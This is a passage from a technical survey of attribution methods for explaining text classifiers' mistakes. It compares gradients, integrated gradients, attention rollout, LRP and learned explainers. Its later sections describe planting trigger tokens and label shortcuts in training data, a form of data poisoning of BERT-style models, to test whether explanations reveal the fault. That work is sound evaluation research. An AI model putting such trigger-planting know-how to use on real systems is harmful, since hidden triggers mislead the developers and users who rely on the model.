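Gradient methods use the vectors that represent words, because a vector can change by a tiny amount and a word cannot. The gradient for token i, usually written ∇_i f_c(x), has one entry for each number in the token's vector x_i, or 768 entries in BERT-base. Each entry is the rate at which the output for class c changes as that number increases. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every token, however long the text is.

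A large gradient means that the output is sensitive to the token's vector. It doesn't follow that the token contributed much to the prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, keep these properties apart as sensitivity and saliency. To estimate saliency, gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector:

s(i) = ∇_i f_c(x) · x_i

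Near the original text, the classifier behaves almost like a linear function of the token vectors. If it were exactly linear, shrinking all the vectors to zero would lower the output by the sum of these scores:

f_c(x) − f_c(0) ≈ Σ ∇_i f_c(x) · x_i

Gradient × input compares the text with an input of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It uses the gradient at the text to estimate how much the classifier's output differs between the two inputs. In a logistic regression, this estimate is exact for the logit, and a word's score is its coefficient times its count. In a transformer, the gradient can change between the text and the all-zeros input, so the estimate can be far off.

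### Turning a vector into one score

There are several ways to get one score per token from the gradient. Suppose token vectors have only two numbers, and "funny" has the vector (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4).

| Method | Calculation | Score | Has a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 | Yes |
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 | No |
| L2 norm | √(9 + 16) | 5 | No |
| Dot product with the token's vector | 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 | 2 | Yes |

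The L1 and L2 norms are never negative, so they can show that a wrong prediction was sensitive to "funny", but not whether "funny" pushed the classifier towards the wrong label or away from it. Some researchers average the absolute values, which gives the same ranking as the L1 norm. The plain mean has a sign, but it is not very useful because it shows what would happen if every number in the vector rose by the same small amount, which has little to do with the word's presence. In the example, the mean is negative and the dot product is positive.

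Norms also complicate explanations of the difference between the predicted class and the gold class. An investigator can subtract one class's dot-product scores from the other's, but has to subtract gradients before taking the norm. For example, suppose a token's gradient is (3, −4) for the predicted class and (−3, 4) for the gold class. Both gradients have an L2 norm of 5, so subtracting the norms gives 0. But a small change to the token's vector that raises one output lowers the other, and the gradient of their difference, (6, −8), has a norm of 10.

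A gradient-based explanation can use the gradient of either the logit or the probability. In a two-class classifier that computes the probability p from a single logit, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. At p = 0.98, this factor is about 0.02. It shrinks every token's score in a text by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. But across texts, scores based on probabilities will look small wherever the classifier is confident, including when it is confidently wrong.

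Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest from gradient × input. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names would find support in the first explanation but not in the second.

### Redundant words and integrated gradients

Gradients can be zero even for words that determine the label. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a small network that computes

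f = min(a + b, 1)

Let a and b stand for two words, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the output be a + b, capped at 1. Either word alone is enough for the full output of 1. When both are present, a + b is 2, so changing a or b slightly doesn't affect the output. The gradient and gradient × input are therefore 0 for both words. Removing either word alone also leaves the output at 1, so occlusion misses both, much as it did with "terrible" and "awful".

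Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solves this by measuring the gradient at many points. It starts from a baseline b that stands for "no information", moves in a straight line to the actual text, and averages the gradients along the way:

IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f_c(b + t(x − b)) dt

In the example, the baseline is a = b = 0, and both values rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each word is 1 over the first half of the path, where a + b is below 1, and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and each value changes by 1, so each word scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

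A text with redundant cues can mislead an investigator who uses only gradients or occlusion. For example, a classifier might call a harmless comment toxic because it contains "Muslim" and "gay", when either word alone would be enough. Both words may score close to zero, and an irrelevant word may score highest. An investigator who deletes "Muslim" to test it will see the same label and may wrongly conclude that the word plays no part in the error. Integrated gradients would give both words a substantial score.

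Those scores do not show that the words are redundant, however. Three different classifiers can all give 0.5 to each word:

| Classifier | Output with both words | Output with one word | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1): either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (a + b) / 2: the effects add up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| a × b: both words are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

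The pairwise masking test used on "hardly funny" can distinguish the three. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it satisfies certain axioms. One is sensitivity, which requires a feature to have a nonzero score if the text and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Plain gradients fail this. Another is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but the two methods can still disagree. For f = min(a, b) with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to a, because a is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input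 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

A third axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, violates it. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that both compute max(0, a − 1 − b) for positive inputs but subtract the 1 at different stages. At a = 3 and b = 1, DeepLIFT's rules give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's sensitivity to where the 1 is subtracted is a defect for someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the words, but it might not be for someone looking for the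 faulty step inside the network.

Integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies the full set of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it still depends on assumptions. Each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

**Choosing a baseline.** For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros. No real token has this vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. Other researchers use the mask token, the unknown-word token, a padding token or the average of all token vectors. The choice can change the scores a lot. If the baseline in the redundant-words example were a = 0.5 and b = 0, as if the replacement for the first word already carried half of its meaning, the path would reach the limit after a third of its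 length. The scores would then be 0.17 for the first word and 0.33 for the second, even though the two words play identical roles in the classifier.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the classifier's output for the baseline is close to zero. In a two-class task, a probability near zero for one class means a probability near one for the other, so a neutral baseline would instead give each class a probability of about 0.5. Even with a neutral baseline, most points along the path mix a token with the baseline and correspond to no text. The classifier was not trained on such inputs, which is also a weakness of masked texts.

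**Choosing the number of points.** Software approximates the integral with an average over a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the true total, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness lets users check whether they have enough points by adding up the scores. With five evenly spaced points, the redundant words score 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8 instead of the correct 1. With 25 points, they score 0.48 each, for a total of 0.96. This check does not reveal a bad baseline, because the scores add up correctly for any baseline.

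### Attention weights and attention rollout

A transformer computes attention weights anyway, so they cost nothing extra. In each head, the classification token has a query vector q, and every token t has a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t. The weight on token t is

α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors with these weights, Σ α_t v_t. It is tempting to treat α_t as the importance of token t.

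The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, which gives 144 sets of weights. A common shortcut is to average the weights across the last layer's heads, or to use the largest weight from any of them. But by the last layer, the vector at the position of "funny" no longer represents only that word, because earlier layers have mixed in information from the rest of the text.

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace this mixing back to the original tokens. Each layer also has a residual connection, which copies a token's vector forward and adds it to the layer's result. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets out the calculation, rollout averages the heads of layer l into one matrix Ā(l) and gives the residual connection half of the weight:

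Â(l) = 0.5 Ā(l) + 0.5 I

Here, I is the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself. Rollout multiplies the matrices from all the layers together and takes the row for the classification token.

Suppose a two-layer classifier receives the input "hardly funny". In the second layer, the classification token attends only to "funny", so the last layer's attention weights give "hardly" an importance of 0. In the first layer, the classification token attends only to itself, but "funny" puts a weight of 0.6 on "hardly" and 0.4 on itself. After the residual connection, the vector for "funny" is 0.3 "hardly" and 0.7 "funny". The classification token takes half of its content from that vector, so rollout gives 0.15 to "hardly", 0.35 to "funny" and 0.5 to the classification token itself.

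*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* also proposes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of a network of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token. It is much slower than rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for attention flow.

Rollout gives the same scores whichever class the investigator asks about, which is a serious limitation for studying mistakes. If a classifier confuses "neutral" with "contradiction", rollout gives one list of important tokens for both and cannot show which tokens favoured the wrong class. Rollout also uses only the attention weights, although the value vectors and the layers between the attention steps affect the output too. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) warns that terms such as "information flow" describe the rollout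 calculation, not the exact path of information through the transformer.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers began to debate whether attention weights explain predictions before transformers were the usual choice for text classification. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested neural networks with attention on a variety of language tasks. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could often produce equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

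Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the network, so the network might never have produced those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They also proposed three other tests: replacing the weights with uniform ones, measuring how much the weights vary between training runs, and testing frozen weights from trained models in a diagnostic setup. They found alternative weights, but these performed poorly on the diagnostic, which suggested that the original weights contained something useful.

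The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. If different weights can give the same label, the weights alone do not determine the label. But the original weights may still have contributed to the original prediction, since a classifier can reach the same answer in several ways.

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova tried to settle the debate over attention as explanation by asking who needs the explanation and why. The goal in most of the papers was to find the tokens that mattered most for a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Bastings and Filippova saw no reason to prefer attention to gradients, occlusion or relevance propagation for that purpose. Those methods account for the whole path from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step of the computation. Attention needs only a forward pass, but adding a backward pass is still fast, and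 computing a gradient takes one line of code. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients instead of just using the gradients.

They still consider the role of individual attention heads worth studying, and they cite a study in which highlights from attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. They also report that text classification may be an unfavourable test of attention, because random attention weights barely reduce a classifier's accuracy, while uniform weights make a translation model perform much worse. Much of the early evidence came from recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so it does not transfer directly to BERT.

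### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* approaches the dispute mathematically. It studies a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear layer, which is simple enough to write the explanations as formulas. With a single head, the output is

f(x) = Σ α_t (w · v_t)

where w is the weight vector of the final layer. The text is positive if f(x) is above 0. Each token's term has two factors: α_t, the amount of attention it receives, and w · v_t, the effect of its value vector on the output. An explanation based on attention uses only α_t.

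Suppose "hardly" has an attention weight of 0.06 and w · v_t = −1, while "funny" has a weight of 0.04 and w · v_t = 3. "Hardly" has the higher attention weight, but it contributes −0.06 to the output while "funny" contributes +0.12, which is twice the effect in the opposite direction. A token with w · v_t = 0 would contribute nothing, whatever its attention weight.

The gradient for token t does include the final layer:

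∇_t f = α_t W_vᵀw + (α_t / √d) [w · (v_t − v̄)] W_kᵀq

W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce the value and key vectors, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The left-hand term describes how changing the token would alter its value vector, and the right-hand term describes how it would alter the attention the token receives. Since α_t appears in both terms, gradients and attention weights are partly correlated in this model, which may explain why some studies found a connection between them. According to the paper, this need not hold in deeper networks.

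For LIME, the paper derives an approximation for long texts of distinct words:

score(t) ≈ (3/2) [α_t (w · v_t) − α′_t (w · v′_t)]

The primed symbols refer to the unknown-word token in the same position. LIME thus compares the token's contribution with its replacement's, so a word scores near zero if the classifier treats the two alike.

In the paper's example of a sentiment classifier, every method rates "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input show that it counts against a positive label. Only the attention weights rank "popular" highest. The paper concludes that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights. The formulas support this for one layer without residual connections, but approximation errors could build up over the layers of a real transformer. The objection to attention weights alone still applies in a deeper network, which does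 even more computation after each attention step.

### Combining attention with gradients

Some researchers use gradients to add the missing information about the output. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) starts from an existing method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for a chosen class, with negative gradients set to zero, and averages the products over all heads and layers. Each entry in the resulting matrix M estimates how much one token's attention to another supports the class.

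They then use M to define a new game for Shapley values. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a set of tokens S is the sum of the entries from the classification token to those tokens:

v(S) = Σ M(CLS, i), summed over the tokens i in S

Ordinary Shapley values need the classifier's output for many masked texts, but this game needs none. Because v(S) is a plain sum, token i adds the same amount to any set it joins, so the Shapley calculation just returns the token's own entry, M(CLS, i).

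Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the values are faithful only to this substitute game, and so reflect the classifier only as well as the game does. Setting negative gradients to zero also hides evidence against the class. If a classifier labels a negative review positive, the scores for "positive" leave out any words that counted towards the correct label. The investigator has to compute the scores for "negative" separately to find those words.

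### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with a class's logit and divides it among the units of the last layer. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and continues until it reaches the tokens. The total stays the same at every layer, apart from small amounts that go to constant terms.

In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

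R(i) = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R(j)

Here z_i is the activation of input i, w_ij is the weight from input i to unit j, and z_j is the activation of unit j. Suppose a unit has an activation and a relevance of 2, and it received +3 from one input and −1 from another. Those inputs get relevances of 3 and −1, which again add up to 2.

The main difficulty in a transformer is attention, because each head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. Standard LRP for transformers treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, gives half to each and traces the attention half back to the queries and keys. This could matter for a word like "hardly" if its main effect is to change the attention weight on "funny", because standard LRP cannot attribute that effect to "hardly".

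ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), divides the final logit among the outputs of all the layers and traces the attention part back to the tokens. It does not trace the output of the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately after the attention step, so part of the logit is assigned to a layer instead of a word. The paper also tested GPT-2 on grammatical choices where certain words in the sentence determine the right answer, and found that the model was considerably more likely to fail when those words contributed little to the logit.

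Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They had models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and used each method to explain the difference between the two forms' logits. They counted a token as correct if it belonged to the verb's subject, and used only sentences for which the model chose the right form. The table gives the share of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens was part of the subject.

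| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not available | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

No method was best on every model. The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT but was little better than chance on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differed so much. Gradient × input did poorly on every model, even though Arras and colleagues prove that LRP is a form of gradient × input that treats a few nonlinear steps as linear. On GPT-2, that change alone raised the score from 0.262 to 0.738.

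The results may not carry over to classification errors. Choosing a verb form depends on one clear clue, while the evidence for a sentiment label may be spread across a whole review. A model could also use other words to pick the right form, and a faithful method would then lose points for highlighting them. The scores also depend on correct reference answers. Arras and colleagues found that the earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit often marked the wrong subject in sentences with several clauses. On another measure, which rewards ranking the subject highly, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small in the earlier evaluation and 0.81 with the corrected subjects.

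### Classifiers altered to explain themselves

All these methods try to explain a network that wasn't designed to be explained. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) changes the classifier instead. For a given text, a conventional network computes approximately W(x)x + b(x), a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights W(x) could serve as an explanation, but they leave out b(x) and often highlight irrelevant words.

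Wang and colleagues remove all the constant terms and replace each linear step with a B-cos transformation:

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · (ŵ · x)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear step. With B = 1.5, the setting in the main experiments, a cosine of 0.9 multiplies the linear result by 0.95 and a cosine of 0.25 halves it. Training therefore favours weights that closely match patterns relevant to the task. Each step multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the text, so the product of these matrices gives one set of weights for the whole network. The resulting token scores add up exactly to the logit.

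They converted BERT and fine-tuned it on news topics, film reviews and hate speech. Accuracy fell by about one point on news and hate speech and by 4.21 points on film reviews. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring tokens and recorded the average drop in the predicted class's probability. The built-in explanations beat the best method for ordinary BERT by 14.63 points on average. But that comparison involves two different models, and one may be more sensitive to masking. When they applied LIME to the converted classifier, it scored only 5 to 6 points lower than the built-in explanations on news and film reviews, although the gap was larger on hate speech. Five annotators also compared explanations for 50 texts on which both classifiers predicted the same label, and found the built-in ones easier to understand than those of three other methods.

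The scores add up exactly, but they do not predict what would happen if a word changed, because the weights W(x) depend on every word in the text. Replacing "hardly", for example, would also change the weights on "funny".

A converted classifier also makes its own mistakes. In the hate-speech test data, 49.0% of the posts containing "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT labelled 52.9% of them positive, while the converted model labelled 56.9% positive at B = 1.5 and 73.5% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues say the clearer explanations make such shortcuts easier to spot, but the conversion seems to have strengthened this one. Like training on masked texts, B-cos suits a team about to build a classifier rather than one trying to explain an existing classifier's mistake.

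### Learning token scores from attention

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, ExpNet, to explain it. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from the classification token to that token, and from that token back, in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1. ExpNet has only 417 parameters.

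Mihaila trained it to predict which words people mark as reasons for the correct label. The hate-speech data already had such annotations. For sentiment and grammaticality, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated the training texts, and people annotated the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked words it found with the share of its choices that were right, was higher than that of all 13 other methods on every task:

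| Test task | ExpNet | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.468 | 0.356 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| Sentiment | 0.398 | 0.350 |

Part of ExpNet's advantage may come from how Mihaila used the scores to select tokens. ExpNet could select a different number of tokens for each text, while the other methods had to select the same number for every text in a dataset, such as three for sentiment.

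A more basic problem for explaining mistakes is that Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly, reasoning that attention patterns may be unreliable when the model is wrong. ExpNet's scores also do not depend on the class, because its 24 inputs contain no information about the output. The scores measure plausibility, so ExpNet might overlook a cause that looks absurd to a person, such as an exclamation mark.

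### What internal access offers and what it costs

The table covers the methods that explain an existing classifier.

| Method | Passes through the classifier | Shows for or against | Depends on the class | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | Yes | L1 or L2 norm |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Yes | Logit or probability |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300, forward and backward | Yes | Yes | Baseline, number of steps |
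| Attention rollout | 1 forward | No | No | How to combine heads |
| LRP and AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Yes | Rule for each type of layer |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | Yes | Yes | How to divide up each layer |
| ExpNet | 1 forward | No | No | Annotated texts for training |

Most of these methods are much faster than LIME with its default of 5,000 copies, but access to the internals does not guarantee speed. Wang and colleagues timed explanations of ordinary BERT's predictions on 100 film reviews, using one graphics processor. LIME took 6.8 seconds with their settings, while sequential integrated gradients, which treats each word separately, took 67.5 seconds. DecompX, which divides up the output through the layers, took 0.8 seconds but needed more than twice as much memory as LIME. The B-cos classifier's explanations of its own predictions took 0.08 seconds.

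None of the methods in the table uses random sampling to explain a text, so repeating the calculation gives the same scores, apart from rounding. An investigator can attribute any difference between two explanations to a change in the text, the classifier or the settings. As with occlusion, the scores can still be misleading even though they are repeatable.

Internal access also lets an investigator examine the layers between input and output, which query-only methods cannot do. LRP assigns relevance to the units of every layer, and ALTI-Logit can report the contribution of each attention head. For "hardly funny", an investigator could check how the relevance at the position of "funny" changes from layer to layer, and whether any head passes information to it from "hardly".

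Methods that use a classifier's internals often need new code for each architecture. Gradients work on any differentiable network with no changes, but LRP needs a rule for every type of layer. ALTI-Logit was written for models that normalise their vectors before each attention step. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama but not to BERT, which normalises afterward, because that would have required a substantial redesign. This is a considerable drawback for text classification, where BERT and similar models are so common.

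Better software is reducing this burden. Arras and colleagues implemented AttnLRP by modifying only the nonlinear steps and leaving the rest to standard gradient software, which made it almost twice as fast on BERT as the original toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies its rules to the individual operations that the gradient software records, such as additions and multiplications, instead of to whole layers. DynamicLRP still requires full access to the network, although the paper's title calls it model-agnostic.

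## Which methods find a fault that was planted on purpose?

Nobody has a list of the words behind an ordinary classifier's predictions, so there is no right answer to check an attribution against. Masking tests are a common substitute, but the many versions often give conflicting results about which explanation is better (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *DeepFaith*).

When researchers plant a fault in a classifier, they can check explanations of its mistakes against a known cause. Suppose a researcher inserts a made-up word into some film reviews, labels all of those reviews positive, and trains a classifier on them. If the classifier then classifies any review containing that word as positive, even a scathing one, the word must be the cause. It should therefore receive the highest score in an explanation of the prediction.

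### Planting a shortcut and checking that the classifier learned it

Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for debugging text classifiers. They invented tokens that did not occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1", and used them to build three kinds of shortcut.

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | #0 gives label 0, and #1 gives label 1 |
| Token in context | #0 and #1 set the label only if a third token is also in the text |
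| Ordered pair | #0 before #1 gives label 0, and #1 before #0 gives label 1 |

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone does not predict a negative label and word order matters.

To make each planted example, they copied a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, regardless of what the text was about. These examples made each dataset 20% larger, so about one training text in six contained the shortcut. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token would be predictive on its own.

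The experiments used three datasets: SST2, which has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens; IMDB, which has reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, were each trained on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

A classifier might ignore the planted tokens, or find other words that predict the label just as well, so Bastings and colleagues ran two checks. First they tested each classifier on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Every classifier got at least 99.7% of them right, which means it had learned the rule. Then they tested classifiers trained only on the original data on the same texts. These got 50% right, no better than guessing, so the other words in the texts did not help predict the label.

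The shortcuts lowered average accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not have noticed them.

In about half of these test texts, the planted label would match the real one by chance. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. This version is closer to the study of mistakes, because a person reading the text would call the classifier's answer wrong.

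### How well each method found the shortcut

The protocol uses two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to see the whole shortcut. If the shortcut is an ordered pair and an explanation ranks #0 first and #1 seventh, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

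The table gives the lowest, highest and average precision over the nine combinations. The rows for integrated gradients use logits and 1,000 steps.

| Method | BERT, range | BERT, average | LSTM, range | LSTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.59–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.66 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.84 |
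| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35–1.00 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.38–0.45 | 0.42 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.35 |

On BERT, the gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, performed best. LIME matched it on single tokens but did worse by at least 0.10 on all six two-token shortcuts, often finding one token and missing the other. Although LIME's precision was 0.77 for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews, a reader would have had to go through 97 tokens on average to see both parts, compared with only two using the gradient norm.

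The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For single tokens in SST2, it was 0.79 with a padding token as the baseline, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.29 with zeros. On IMDB, it was 0.28 with the padding token and 0.99 with the mask token, so a developer who picked the best baseline on SST2 would have chosen badly for IMDB.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit also hurt integrated gradients. With the mask token as the baseline, its precision on single tokens in toxic comments fell from 0.70 to 0.28. Because the rescaling varies along the path, this choice can change the ranking of the tokens, which it can't do with a plain gradient. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

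The methods ranked very differently on the LSTM. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB. The gradient norm scored only about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

Each figure comes from one trained classifier and one run. The best four methods on the LSTM average between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to rank with any confidence. The gradient norm's lead on BERT is more convincing because it appeared on six separately trained classifiers.

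However, the test suits methods whose scores have no sign, such as the gradient norm. A planted token always pushes the classifier towards the label it predicts, so the score does not need to show the direction. The missing sign would matter more for a natural mistake.

### Why another test found the shortcut only 12% of the time

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) got much worse results from a similar experiment in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They took 30% of the training texts in SST2 and added "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones, then fine-tuned BERT. Gradients gave the planted word the highest score of any token in only 12.1% of texts, and integrated gradients did so in 13.5%.

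Bastings and colleagues attribute this to how Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each gradient to a single score. To keep a sign, Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries instead of taking a norm, so large positive and negative entries could cancel out. When Bastings and colleagues replaced the norm with the mean in their own tests, precision on single tokens in SST2 fell from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43.

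Even after that big drop, a gap remains between 41% and 12%. Part of the reason may be that Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" only to reviews that were already positive. Words such as "wonderful" could then predict the label just as well, and an explanation that ranked "wonderful" first might have been right. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels regardless of the text, and confirmed it with their second check.

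Pezeshkpour and colleagues had more success with training-feature attribution, which also uses the training data. A token score can only highlight words in the text being explained, whereas this method looks for the words that made certain training texts influential. It ranks the training texts by their influence on the prediction, or by their similarity to the explained text in the classifier's last layer, and then looks for words that distinguish the top 10% from the bottom 10%. The best version, which used similarity and a logistic regression on word counts, found the planted word 99.0% of the time. Other versions found it between 30.1% and 67.0% of the time.

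The method can also reveal some patterns that token scores cannot. In one dataset of sentence pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, and classifiers tend to conclude wrongly that the second follows from the first. Highlighting words in such a pair does not reveal the overlap, because all of the second sentence's words overlap. The training texts also contain words that don't overlap, so the method can reveal the pattern by picking out the ones that do. The best version's top word overlapped in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for random choices.

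### Shortcuts that are less obvious

The invented tokens are easy to find because they never occur in normal English, always determine the label, and appear in about a sixth of the training texts. Natural shortcuts are rarely so clear-cut.

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argued for more realistic faults and proposed a shared collection of faulty classifiers, but they did not compare explanation methods. They want a planted fault to be adoptable, meaning that the classifier will learn it, and natural, meaning that the altered texts still read like normal ones. They describe a fault's strength by its productivity and coverage. Productivity is the share of texts containing the fault that have the most common label among those texts, and coverage is the share of all texts that contain the fault. The shortcuts that Bastings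 and colleagues planted had a productivity of 1 and a coverage of about 0.17.

A subtle fault is harder for the classifier to learn, but Idahl and colleagues show that a planted fault can be both subtle and learnable. They deleted every negative review that contained "movie" from the training data. The remaining reviews were all genuine, with no words added, but every one that contained "movie" was now labeled positive. A BERT classifier trained on them correctly classified only 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie".

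This fault affected fewer than 3.3% of the texts. A developer who picked 20 reviews at random would have about an even chance of seeing none with "movie" in them, and no explanation method could then reveal the fault. Most tests avoid this problem because researchers usually explain only texts that contain the planted fault. Looking only at misclassified texts should improve the developer's odds, because a shortcut that causes mistakes will be more common among them.

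A shortcut can also be broader than one particular word. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants three classes of shortcut of adjustable strength, based on the occurrence of terms, the style of the text and the concepts it mentions. In one example, any of several synonyms, such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking", signals a positive review. Each explanation might correctly highlight the synonym in that text, but a developer would have to compare many texts to see that the synonyms belong together. Bastings and colleagues chose lexical shortcuts partly because highlighted words are a natural way to show them, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

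### Shortcuts the tester does not know about

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted and could look for it in the scores. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* studies the case where the person reading the explanations does not know. It covers only images, specifically X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each added to the images of one class.

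The paper counts a model as faulty if adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes moves more than 85% of them into the signal's class. It counts a model as clean if fewer than 10% move for every signal and class. It then compares the faulty and clean models' attributions using a measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones.

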